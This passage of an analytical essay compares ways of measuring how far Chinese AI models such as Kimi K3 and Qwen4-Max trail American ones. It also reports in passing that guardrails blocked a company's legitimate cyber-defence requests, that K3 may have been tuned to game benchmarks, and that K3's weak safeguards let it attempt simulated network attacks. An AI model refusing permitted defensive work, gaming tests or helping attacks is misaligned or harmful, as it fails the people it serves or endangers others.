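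The third method fits a trend line to each side's best models and measures the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this because one lucky or unlucky model has less influence on the result. But the result depends on the shape of the fitted curve, and a trend line hides sudden changes. scaling01 concedes that the method could underrate K3 if K3 was a real break from the Chinese trend.

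scaling01 applied all three methods to K3 the day after its launch:

| Index | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Nearest rivals | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis | Interpolation | 1.5 |
| Artificial Analysis | Trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI, preliminary | Nearest rivals | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI, preliminary | Interpolation | 5.3 |
| ECI, preliminary | Trend lines | 6.1 |
| ECI, preliminary | Trend line, looking forward | 11 |

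Among the backward-looking figures, the choice of index makes the biggest difference. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3's nearest rivals were Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which were 37 and 49 days old. On ECI, they were GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were more than four and more than five months old. By scaling01's count, agentic tasks and short coding problems, which suited K3, made up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index. The preliminary ECI score included FrontierMath, where K3 did badly. Trend lines from scaling01 also differed by index, with Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never catching up on ECI.

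Comparing trend lines instead of nearest rivals adds roughly another month to the estimated lead on either index, because the Chinese trend line also reflects earlier models that were further behind.

The forward-looking figure uses a different target, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161 and calculated that the Chinese trend line would reach that score on March 7, 2027, with a 90% band from late December to mid-June. That is 11 months after Mythos Preview came out in April 2026 but less than eight months after K3's launch, so the choice of start date accounts for about three of the 11 months. The target score is also uncertain, because Epoch AI had no score for Mythos Preview and scaling01 had to convert one from Anthropic's own version of the index. Using Moonshot's trend instead of China's would cut the 11 months to 8.6.

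Mythos Preview did not affect the nearest-rival estimates, because K3 was far behind it. The weakness of these backward-looking estimates is that they would have been the same if Anthropic's model had been twice as far ahead.

#### How large the error is

The score itself can also be wrong, especially in launch week. scaling01 first used K3's Artificial Analysis score to predict an ECI of 158.3. A calculation from the first few benchmark results then gave 155.5. By September 1, with more results available, Epoch AI had K3 at 157.3, which was closer to the rough prediction than to the calculation from early results.

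In Epoch AI's data, the best score has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, so an error of one point equals about 26 days of progress. The change from 155.5 to 157.3 therefore equals about a month and a half.

Even the September score has a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. Epoch AI's trend line for the best models, all of them American, passed those two levels in early December 2025 and mid-April 2026. Measured from K3's launch, that gives a lag of about three to seven months, with a central estimate of 5.1. This range is far too wide to justify reporting the lag to a tenth of a month.

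Estimates for other models vary in the same way. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's index, a lag of 3.4 months. CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. On Epoch AI's September scores, GLM-5.2 falls between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, which were about seven and eight months old.

The two IRT-based methods agree on V4 Pro. Its ECI was 149.2 and GPT-5's was 150.0, so Epoch AI's data support CAISI's finding that V4 Pro matches GPT-5, as well as its estimate of a lag of about eight months. Because Epoch AI uses many benchmarks that CAISI doesn't, this agreement makes it less likely that CAISI's result came from an unfair choice of tests.

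#### Why the same gap can be worth fewer months

The conversion also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Among non-reasoning models, which led until late 2024, the best ECI score rose by only about six points a year. At that pace, a seven-point gap equaled a lead of 14 months, but at the new pace it equals six. A follower can therefore seem to halve its lag without getting any closer in capability.

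The blogger thezvi guessed that K3 was about six months behind, and at least four. He wrote that this was fewer months than before "but the months are denser now". If each month now brings more progress, the same lag can mean a larger score gap in 2026 than in 2024, so it helps to compare the gaps in points as well.

### Why the gap looks smallest in launch week

Most people hear about a lag on launch day, when it is shortest. Suppose a follower releases a model every four months, and its backward-looking lag is six months at each launch. The model then stays the same while the leader keeps improving, so the lag grows by a month each month and reaches almost ten months just before the next launch. The average lag is eight months, but an analyst who writes only in launch weeks will always report six.

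If the lag is L at launch and the follower releases a model every T months, the average lag is L + T/2. The lag at launch therefore understates the average by half the time between releases, or two months in this example.

The same pattern appears in real data. Epoch AI has a rule for calculating the American lead on any given day: take the best Chinese model available and find how long ago the best American model was last at or below its score. The rule treats scores within one ECI point as equal. Applying it to Epoch AI's September 2026 scores gives these results:

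| Date in 2026 | Best Chinese model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| March 30 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.7 |
| March 31 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 4.4 |
| May 18 | Kimi K2.6 | 5.9 |
| May 19 | Qwen3.7-Max | 5.2 |
| July 15 | Qwen3.7-Max | 7.1 |
| July 16 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 |
| September 1 | Kimi K3 | 5.9 |

K3's launch cut the lag in one day from about seven months to just over four. An article in launch week could accurately have reported the smaller number, but by September 1, with K3 still the best Chinese model in the data, the lag had grown by a month and a half.

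The rule causes some of the drop on March 31. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored about one point more than K2.5, which moved the match from before GPT-5's release in August 2025 to just before Gemini 3 Pro's in November. When the leader goes a long time without a major release, a small difference in score can change the estimated lead by months.

The bias is smaller for a country than for one lab because several Chinese labs take turns setting the Chinese record. The longest wait between Chinese records in these data was about two months, though each lab might take longer to replace its own best model.

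An analyst can avoid the bias by averaging over every day, as Epoch AI does. *How far behind are open models* avoids it another way. For each of 17 benchmarks, it sets score thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time from when a closed model first crosses each threshold to when an open-weight model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed them 4.3 months later.

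In the invented example, each new model would cross thresholds that the leader had passed six to ten months earlier. These lags would average about eight months, the same as the daily average. The analysis likewise contains a ten-month lag for Kimi K2.5, which was less than ten months behind overall, because K2.5 was the first open model to cross some thresholds that closed models had passed long before.

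A launch-day lag correctly measures how far the new model trails on the day it comes out, but it is misleading when a writer presents it as the size of a country's lead or compares it with an average from the previous year.

### Published estimates for 2026

Epoch AI's best-known figure is that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The 14-month gap dates from the period before May 2024, when no Chinese model had yet surpassed GPT-4. The newest models in the data are from December 2025, so the average covers three years and is weak evidence about the gap in 2026.

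Applying the same daily rule to Epoch AI's September scores gives an average lead of about 6.0 months for January through August 2026, with a range of 4.4 to 7.7 months. This suggests that the lead, measured in months, shrank slightly.

In May, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28. Comparing open and closed models usually gives a similar answer to comparing Chinese and American ones, because most leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later result for cybersecurity alone, in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

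Other estimates are personal judgments. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects after K3's launch that the gap had fallen from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, put the gap at 2–3 months, or about one generation of models, but gave no method.

| Source | Date | Lag in months | Comparison | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
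| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | 7 (range 4–14) | US and China | ECI, average over every day since 2023 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 | US and China | IRT with trend lines |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule | Closed and open | ECI, average over every day since January |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | 8–10 private, 4–6 public | Closed and open | Time between threshold crossings |
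| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | 3.4 | Closed models and GLM-5.2 | Nearest rival on Artificial Analysis's index |
| AISI | By July 2026 | 4–7, cybersecurity only | Closed and open | Matching with older models |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3, or 6.1 | US and China | Preliminary ECI, nearest rivals or trend lines |
| Interconnects | July 2026 | 3–5 | US and China, or closed and open | Judgment |
| thezvi | July 2026 | At least 4, probably 6 | Closed models and Kimi K3 | Judgment |
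| China Daily | October 2026 | 2–3 | US and China | Zhang's judgment |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7, cybersecurity only | Closed and open | ECI for cybersecurity |

Much of the apparent disagreement between these estimates comes from whether the tests are public. *How far behind are open models* puts open models eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks but four to six months behind on public ones. This is probably because their developers train more heavily on tasks like those in public tests. If so, CAISI's estimate is longer than many others partly because it uses private tests.

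The longer lag on private tests may have other causes. Evaluators often rent open models from hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. OpenAI's access to many FrontierMath problems may also have raised its scores and made open models look further behind. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the initial decisions about which data points to accept, though the human researchers reviewed them and overruled several.

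The spread also depends partly on how an analyst treats uncertainty. To get its four-month figure, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated ECI. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model's central score to be higher instead raises the estimated lag to six months.

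The 5% rule gives the follower the benefit of the doubt. Noisier scores make it harder to show that the follower is behind, so they make the lag look shorter. Epoch AI also found an average gap of eight ECI points over the same period. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months, much closer to the stricter estimate.

Most estimates that have a stated method and a broad set of tests fall between four and eight months. Shorter estimates tend to come from public benchmarks, launch weeks or lenient rules, and longer ones from private benchmarks. None of these estimates supports the "matter of weeks" that some articles reported after K3, though scaling01's result of 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index comes close.

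### Why a gap of 3% is not an amount of time

News reports often give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. In October 2026, China Daily cited the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence in reporting that Chinese models had cut the gap to about 3%, from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave the firm's figure for June. Neither article explains what the percentages measure. ChinaTechNews mentions a ranking by LiveBench, a benchmark, but doesn't say whether the 6% came from it.

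Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual report, put the gap at only 2.7% in March. The Next Web (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led Arena's ranking with 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

That percentage has no useful meaning, because zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction about who wins a vote, but the percentage gap would fall to 1.6%. A 39-point gap means that the American model should win about 56% of votes between the two.

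The percentage gap between two ECI scores also depends on how the scale was set. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers describe AI capabilities. In September, Fable 5 scored 162.5 and K3 scored 157.3, a gap of 3.2%. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the scores would be 62.5 and 57.3, a gap of 8.3%. On both scales the gap is about five points, or roughly four and a half months at the recent pace of improvement.

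A percentage of tasks solved has a real zero, but you can't convert a gap in percentages into months unless you know how fast scores on that test are rising. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so three points represent less than three weeks of progress. On GPQA-Diamond, CAISI measured 86.9% for GPT-5 and 96% for GPT-5.5, eight and a half months later, so three points represent nearly three months. If a test is saturated, a three-point gap could represent a much longer lag.

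The percentage gap also depends on the test. In the same month as China Daily's report, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 12 points, or 21%, below Claude Opus 5.5's 58 on the new version of Artificial Analysis's index.

If Bloomberg Intelligence used the same tests all year, the gap's fall from 15% to 3% is some evidence that Chinese models gained on American ones on those tests. An analyst would need the American models' earlier scores on the same tests to convert the gap into months, and neither article includes them.

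## Inferring the lead of a lab or a country from its released models

Estimates of a lag in months compare models that companies have chosen to release or announce. Headlines often go further and compare whole labs or countries. To get from "these two models are equal" to "these two countries are equal", a writer needs four premises:

1. The released models are equally capable.
2. Each is the best model its lab has.
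3. Labs with equal models are equally able to build the next one.
4. Each country's best lab represents the country.

The first premise is an ordinary parity claim. For Kimi K3 it was false overall, since Moonshot AI and Artificial Analysis both placed the model behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if Kimi K3 had fully matched the best American model, the other three premises would have remained unproven.

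### Models that labs have not released

Claude Mythos Preview shows how far a lab's best model can be ahead of its best public one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version widely on February 24, 2026, and the company announced the model 42 days later, on April 7. Even then, Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The card describes "a striking leap" in scores over Opus 4.6, the company's previous best. A rival that matched Anthropic's public models in March by matching Opus 4.6 would still have been well behind the model Anthropic was using internally.

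The effect on a measured lag is easy to calculate. Suppose a follower's new model matches an older model from the leader. If the leader used its model internally for *h*_L days before release, and the follower used its own for *h*_F days, then:

lag between labs = lag between releases + *h*_L − *h*_F

If the leader waits 42 days to release a model and the follower waits 14, the labs are 28 days further apart than their releases suggest. If both wait equally long, no correction is needed. Outsiders know little about how long Chinese labs wait. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible" that China had very good models in private, so the gap could even be smaller than the releases suggest.

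The choice of start date matters more when the leader restricts access to its model. The blogger scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level on March 7, 2027. If that is right, the same forecast gives three different lags:

| Start of the count | What Anthropic did that day | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| February 24, 2026 | Let staff use Mythos Preview widely | 12.4 |
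| April 7, 2026 | Announced it for selected partners | 11.0 |
| June 9, 2026 | Released Fable 5, of similar overall ability, to the public | 8.9 |

The last row shows how long ordinary customers will have had an advantage. The first row is closer to the lead of Anthropic's researchers, but it needs adjusting because staff started with an early version, which may have been weaker than the announced one, and because the Chinese lab will also have had its model for some time before releasing it.

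If the secret model is far better than the public one, the capability gap grows and the follower will probably need more time to close it, but the backward-looking lag doesn't grow any further.

There is good evidence that some unreleased models are stronger than released ones. In August, Anthropic's risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Its improvement over Mythos 5 was smaller than the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

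Mills (2026) made a stronger claim in November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reporting from more than two dozen sources that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no scores, so nobody can convert that phrase into a lead in months. The best public evidence is in mathematics, where an unreleased version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of problems. Those results show that the companies had stronger models for mathematics, but not how much stronger the models were at other work.

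Release dates also depend on how cautious a lab is. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when the company prepared to release Astra broadly in September, it initially limited the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. If American labs wait longer and Chinese labs don't, the gap between public models will shrink even if the gap between the labs stays the same. Mills reports a debate at both American companies about keeping future frontier models entirely internal. If they did, Chinese labs could overtake every public American model without gaining on the American labs.

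### Whether equal models mean equal ability to build the next one

A lab's next model depends on its staff, data, computing power and unpublished research, which benchmark scores measure only indirectly. For Mythos Preview, *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from its AI models. A rival with a model equal to Opus 4.6 would therefore have lacked what Anthropic needed to build Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld the details as sensitive and admitted that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", so outsiders must take much of it on trust.

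As AI does more of the research, equal models may become better evidence that two labs are equally capable. By August, Anthropic saw signs that its models were getting faster at automated research and development. But the models that matter here are the ones researchers use inside the lab, such as Model 2, and comparisons of public models leave them out.

#### Computing power

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese labs' shortage of computing power to American export controls on advanced chips and to limited capital. The research company SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". About a week later Moonshot, a Chinese lab with roughly 300 employees, released K3, which was close to the frontier.

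The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* gives several explanations for how Moonshot built Kimi K3. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued that scarcity had forced Moonshot to become more efficient, and that a small lab could build a frontier model even if it couldn't afford to run one for customers. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, also credited Moonshot's research, but pointed out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3* reports that the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand.

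These explanations differ in what they imply for K3's successors, because Moonshot keeps any methods it has invented but can use rented or banned chips only while the supply lasts. K3 also shows only that Moonshot had enough computing power for one very large model. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory models it never intends to release, and a lab with fewer chips can run fewer of these experiments.

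Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese hardware. Within its first month, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This is good evidence that a popular model can be trained on Chinese chips, but weak evidence of frontier ability, because usage depends heavily on price.

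#### Distillation

A lab can also save effort through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice was in mainstream industrial use. The Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. A lab pays for each answer once and can reuse it without limit.

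If a lab relies heavily on distillation, its latest model is weaker evidence of what it could build alone. The US government argues that Chinese labs rely heavily on it. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes Kratsios as saying on July 22 that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot used an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection.

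On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists the American models targeted by each company, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax. According to the Associated Press (2026), the agencies said the practice had gone on since at least late 2024 and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also described companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

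China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, accused the United States of "anxiety and double standards", and said that many AI companies, including American ones, use distillation. The ministry had given the same denial and defense in July, in a statement about K3 translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Distillation is common and not illegal, but that doesn't show that Moonshot refrained from distilling American models. The ministry also ignores a distinction that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations drew in an interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. He said that American labs distill their own large models into smaller ones but don't distill each other's, which would break the owners' terms of service.

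McGuire cites two further signs of distillation. K3 often identifies itself as Claude when users ask, and its writing resembles Fable's. K3 could also have picked up some of this from Claude's answers on the public web. Fable had been on sale for only 37 days when K3 came out, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stage of training. Older Claude models could have contributed for longer.

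People also disagree about how much distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce quoted Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, as saying K3 had proved that Chinese capabilities were real and not just derived from American models.

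Bakker's view deserves extra weight because he works for an American lab, and American labs would benefit if people thought their Chinese rivals were merely copying. Dean Ball of OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about K3. The evidence suggests that distillation helped Moonshot but wasn't enough by itself. Nobody outside the company can say how many months distillation saved. To measure that, Moonshot would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data.

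This uncertainty undermines what the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on the day of the advisory, that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". K3 had already beaten Fable 5 in Arena's front-end coding ranking, which would be hard to do by copying alone. Bessent's argument is stronger for overall ability, where K3 was still behind. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. If American labs kept their best models internal, Chinese labs could no longer query them, and any slowdown in Chinese progress would be a rough measure of that dependence.

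### Whether one lab can represent a country

Three companies compete at the frontier in the United States: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul argues that China's ability is spread over dozens of companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi, so the country would stay in the race even if one or two failed. CAISI also noted "growing depth" in its 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, meaning that an increasing number of Chinese companies were building models at the domestic frontier.

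Comparing only each country's best model ignores this depth, and can overstate or understate a country's strength. A country with one excellent lab looks as strong as a country with five, though it is more exposed to a failed training run or the loss of key staff. Different companies may also lead in different fields. ByteDance, for example, makes one of the most capable video generators, which a ranking of language models leaves out. Gul therefore suspects that no single Chinese company will ever overtake the American leaders on everything, but that several may each pass them in one area.

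American labs also differ from one another. When K3 came out, Google had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro for months because the model was missing its performance targets, especially in coding, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Decoder. A Chinese model could therefore have been ahead of Google's in coding but behind Anthropic's, and neither result alone would have shown where the United States stood. Open weights complicate the comparison further, because once Moonshot publishes a model, other Chinese labs and American labs can all build on it.

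### Why parity between released models still matters

A customer can't buy Model 2. As Axios argued after K3's launch, a model can upend the market without being the world's best if it is nearly as good, cheaper, and available for companies to customize and run themselves. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) describes users in the United States and elsewhere already moving to Chinese models that perform close to the frontier at a fraction of the cost.

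How much a customer saves by using K3 depends on which model it replaces. In Artificial Analysis's tests in July, K3 was only a tenth cheaper per task than Sol, but Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task, so a Fable customer who was content with K3's quality could cut the bill by about two-thirds. K3's weights are open, but the model is too large to run on a single Nvidia DGX B200, a server with eight high-end chips, so most users have to rent it from someone with bigger machines.

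For users, access to a model's abilities can matter more than how strong those abilities are. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* describes a company that tried to use commercial AI tools to defend itself against a cyberattack. Guardrails meant to stop attackers blocked its requests, so it turned to a Chinese model. American models score higher with their safeguards switched off, but that did not help this company.

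Attackers face the same choice between K3, which has weak safeguards, and a stronger American model with filters, and they might well get more from K3. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out simulated attacks. They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access, though their simulated network had no active defenders.

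Clark argues in *Import AI 465* that open weights remove the control over access that most AI policy relies on. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he has an interest in this argument. He also suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to do well on benchmarks in a way that weakened its general ability. That would make K3 less dangerous but would not refute his argument, which depends on what K3 can do and who can get it, not on whether it equals Fable 5.

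Unreleased models matter most for judging which lab is ahead and who will make the next breakthrough, while prices, adoption and misuse depend mainly on released models.

### How officials and analysts used the claims

K3 became an issue in American politics within a day. In his post about K3's first place at Arena, the White House adviser David Sacks complained that America was "tying itself in knots" over bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he added, according to Axios.

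Sacks had evidence that a Chinese model led one coding ranking and was near the frontier on other benchmarks. That evidence didn't show that America was losing, since K3 trailed two American models overall, and a ranking of web pages doesn't measure how regulation affects AI progress. His argument about the future is more reasonable, because a given delay takes up a larger share of a short lead. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had proposed that labs submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. By Epoch AI's rule, the American lead on K3's launch day was 4.4 months, so a 30-day wait would equal a little over a fifth of it. But a lab can keep working on its next model while a review delays the release of a finished one, so the delay would mainly affect its customers and revenue, and would affect its research much less.

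Others drew different lessons from the same result. The Next Web's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose"* reports that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy and the AI critic Gary Marcus wanted a congressional investigation. K3's scores don't show why Moonshot succeeded, so they can't be used to choose between these views.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the joint cybersecurity assessment to argue the opposite of Sacks, and credited America's lead to its innovators and technologists. K3 was behind, but the assessment supported that only for cybersecurity. To show that K3 was behind in overall ability, he needed other available evidence, such as Moonshot's own admission. The assessment also didn't support his explanation of the lead, because it didn't examine why any model did well. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Ro Khanna,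 a Democrat, instead quoted the assessment's warning about K3's weak safeguards (Khanna, 2026). The evidence supports that warning regardless of who is ahead.

Sacks and Lutnick could both cite real results because K3 was much better at building web pages than at attacking software. Each treated K3's performance in one domain as a measure of the whole country's position.

#### Export controls

Analysts disagreed about chip exports even though they mostly agreed that China was behind or had only just caught up. McGuire told Froman that China was staying six to eight months behind by relying on American chips and distillation, and concluded that Washington should tighten its controls. He was careless with some of the evidence. He said Moonshot had claimed that K3 was comparable to Fable, when the company had written that K3 trailed Fable. He also credited the joint assessment with an estimate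 of about six months in cybersecurity, but its text doesn't state a lag in months. It gives scores and a trend chart from which readers could make a rough estimate.

CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* took K3 as a sign that the strategy of restricting China "has shown its limits", and argued that chip controls gain only a handful of years. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) agreed that the strategy has limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in selling chips to China, argued for embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it.

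Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute took a position between these. He wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", much shorter than most estimates based on broad tests. But Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model* reports that he also thought the controls were slowing China's expansion but hadn't stopped its AI development. He was more cautious about the overall picture in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, telling Chow (2026), "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

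To judge whether the controls worked, an analyst would have to estimate how good Chinese models would have been without them, which can't be done from K3's scores. A six-month lag could mean that the controls kept China from reaching parity, or that they made little difference and China would have been six months behind anyway.

Knowing how K3 was trained would be more useful than knowing its rank. If Moonshot did train it on banned chips in Thailand, K3 is evidence that enforcement was weak, but little evidence of how Chinese labs would manage if the controls held. If Moonshot trained it on chips it could obtain legally, K3 is better evidence that a capable lab can work around a shortage. Someone could accept either account and still favor tighter or looser controls, depending on how they weigh a lead of a few months against what they see as the downsides of keeping it.

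## A worked estimate for Alibaba's Qwen4-Max

Alibaba made Qwen4-Max generally available on November 16, 2026, five days after a limited preview began, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). The launch suits a worked example because Alibaba made a specific claim and several outside results followed within ten days.

The estimate starts with what people knew on launch day and changes only when new evidence arrives. It gives the backward-looking lag, or how long before November 16 a leading American lab had a model as good as Qwen4-Max. Each range is meant to have about an 80% chance of containing the true lag. The 80% is a judgment, because there are too few past cases to calibrate it.

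### November 16: what Alibaba claimed

Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max scored near the top of coding benchmarks and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The article opened with Alibaba's broader claim of performance that "rivals Anthropic and OpenAI". The coding claim is the better one to test because it names a domain and two models.

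Fable 5.1 was no longer Anthropic's best model, because the company had released Fable 5.2 on November 9. Fable 5.1 was also at least 73 days old, since Artificial Analysis had ranked it first on September 4.

Alibaba's full results were more modest than the headline claim. The announcement included 16 benchmarks, according to a post on a Korean forum for AI developers (박, 2026, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*). Alibaba's model came first on four, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led the other 12. Fable 5.2 led none, although it scores higher than Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index, so Alibaba probably didn't include it. A week may have been too little time to test it. But Opus 5.5 had been out since September 22 (Blake, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58*), and it is harder to beat than Fable 5.1.

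How much it means to beat Kimi K3.1 Pro depends heavily on the benchmark. In October, the model had the best score of any on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It scored only 25.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, which has 132 tasks and gives no credit for a change that fails any essential check. 杨 (2026) reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that DeepSeek's small V4.1 Flash scored 28%.

Many of the other numbers in the release compare Qwen4-Max with Alibaba's own previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. 杨 (2026), in *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线*, reports that Qwen4-Max matched its predecessor on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with about half as many tokens, at both High and Xhigh reasoning effort. On Work360, a test of professional work that Alibaba wrote, the score rose from 47.74 to 52.69, and 박 reports that the cost per task fell from $4.43 to $1.67. These improvements might matter to customers, but they aren't evidence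 of parity with rival labs.

Alibaba also compared the base model, before any later training, with four other Chinese models. It measured how many bits each needed, on average, to predict a byte of text. Qwen4-Max needed the fewest in all four subjects, including code. This suggests Alibaba had a strong base model by Chinese standards, but Alibaba chose the texts and the comparison included no American model.

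Alibaba also withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, though it had published those of Qwen3.8-Max (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Outsiders therefore have to test the model through Alibaba's service or products. A badly configured host is then less likely to explain a low score, but an evaluator with private tasks has to send them to the company it is evaluating.

### The first estimate

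If the coding claim is right, Qwen4-Max falls between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in coding. Opus 5.5 was 1.8 months old on November 16 and Fable 5.1 was at least 2.4, so the claim implies a lag of roughly two to three months.

That range should be much wider, given the record of earlier claims. Moonshot's claim for K3 mostly held up, so the lower end can stay at two months. But CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro was two to five months longer than DeepSeek's own, and GLM-5.2 did worse at rewriting programs than a model released two months before the oldest rival Z.ai had named. With only three developers to go on, it is safer to allow for the largest revision, which was five months. Adding that to the upper end gives a first estimate of **two to eight months for coding**.

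Alibaba's previous flagship is another reason for caution, because it was much further behind than its August score suggested. That month, Qwen3.8 Max scored 56 on the older version of Artificial Analysis's index, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and one point behind Kimi K3 (The Decoder, *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*). That put it about four points behind Fable 5. On the current version, which relies much more on private tests, the September update scores 34 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*), while GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis first tested on September 3, scores 57.

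Alibaba's announcement offers little evidence of overall ability beyond the 12 benchmarks on which other models were ahead. Most broad estimates of Chinese models' lag in 2026 fall between four and eight months. Qwen4-Max could be better or worse than a typical Chinese flagship, so widening that range by a month at each end gives a first estimate of **three to nine months overall**.

### The same day: Artificial Analysis

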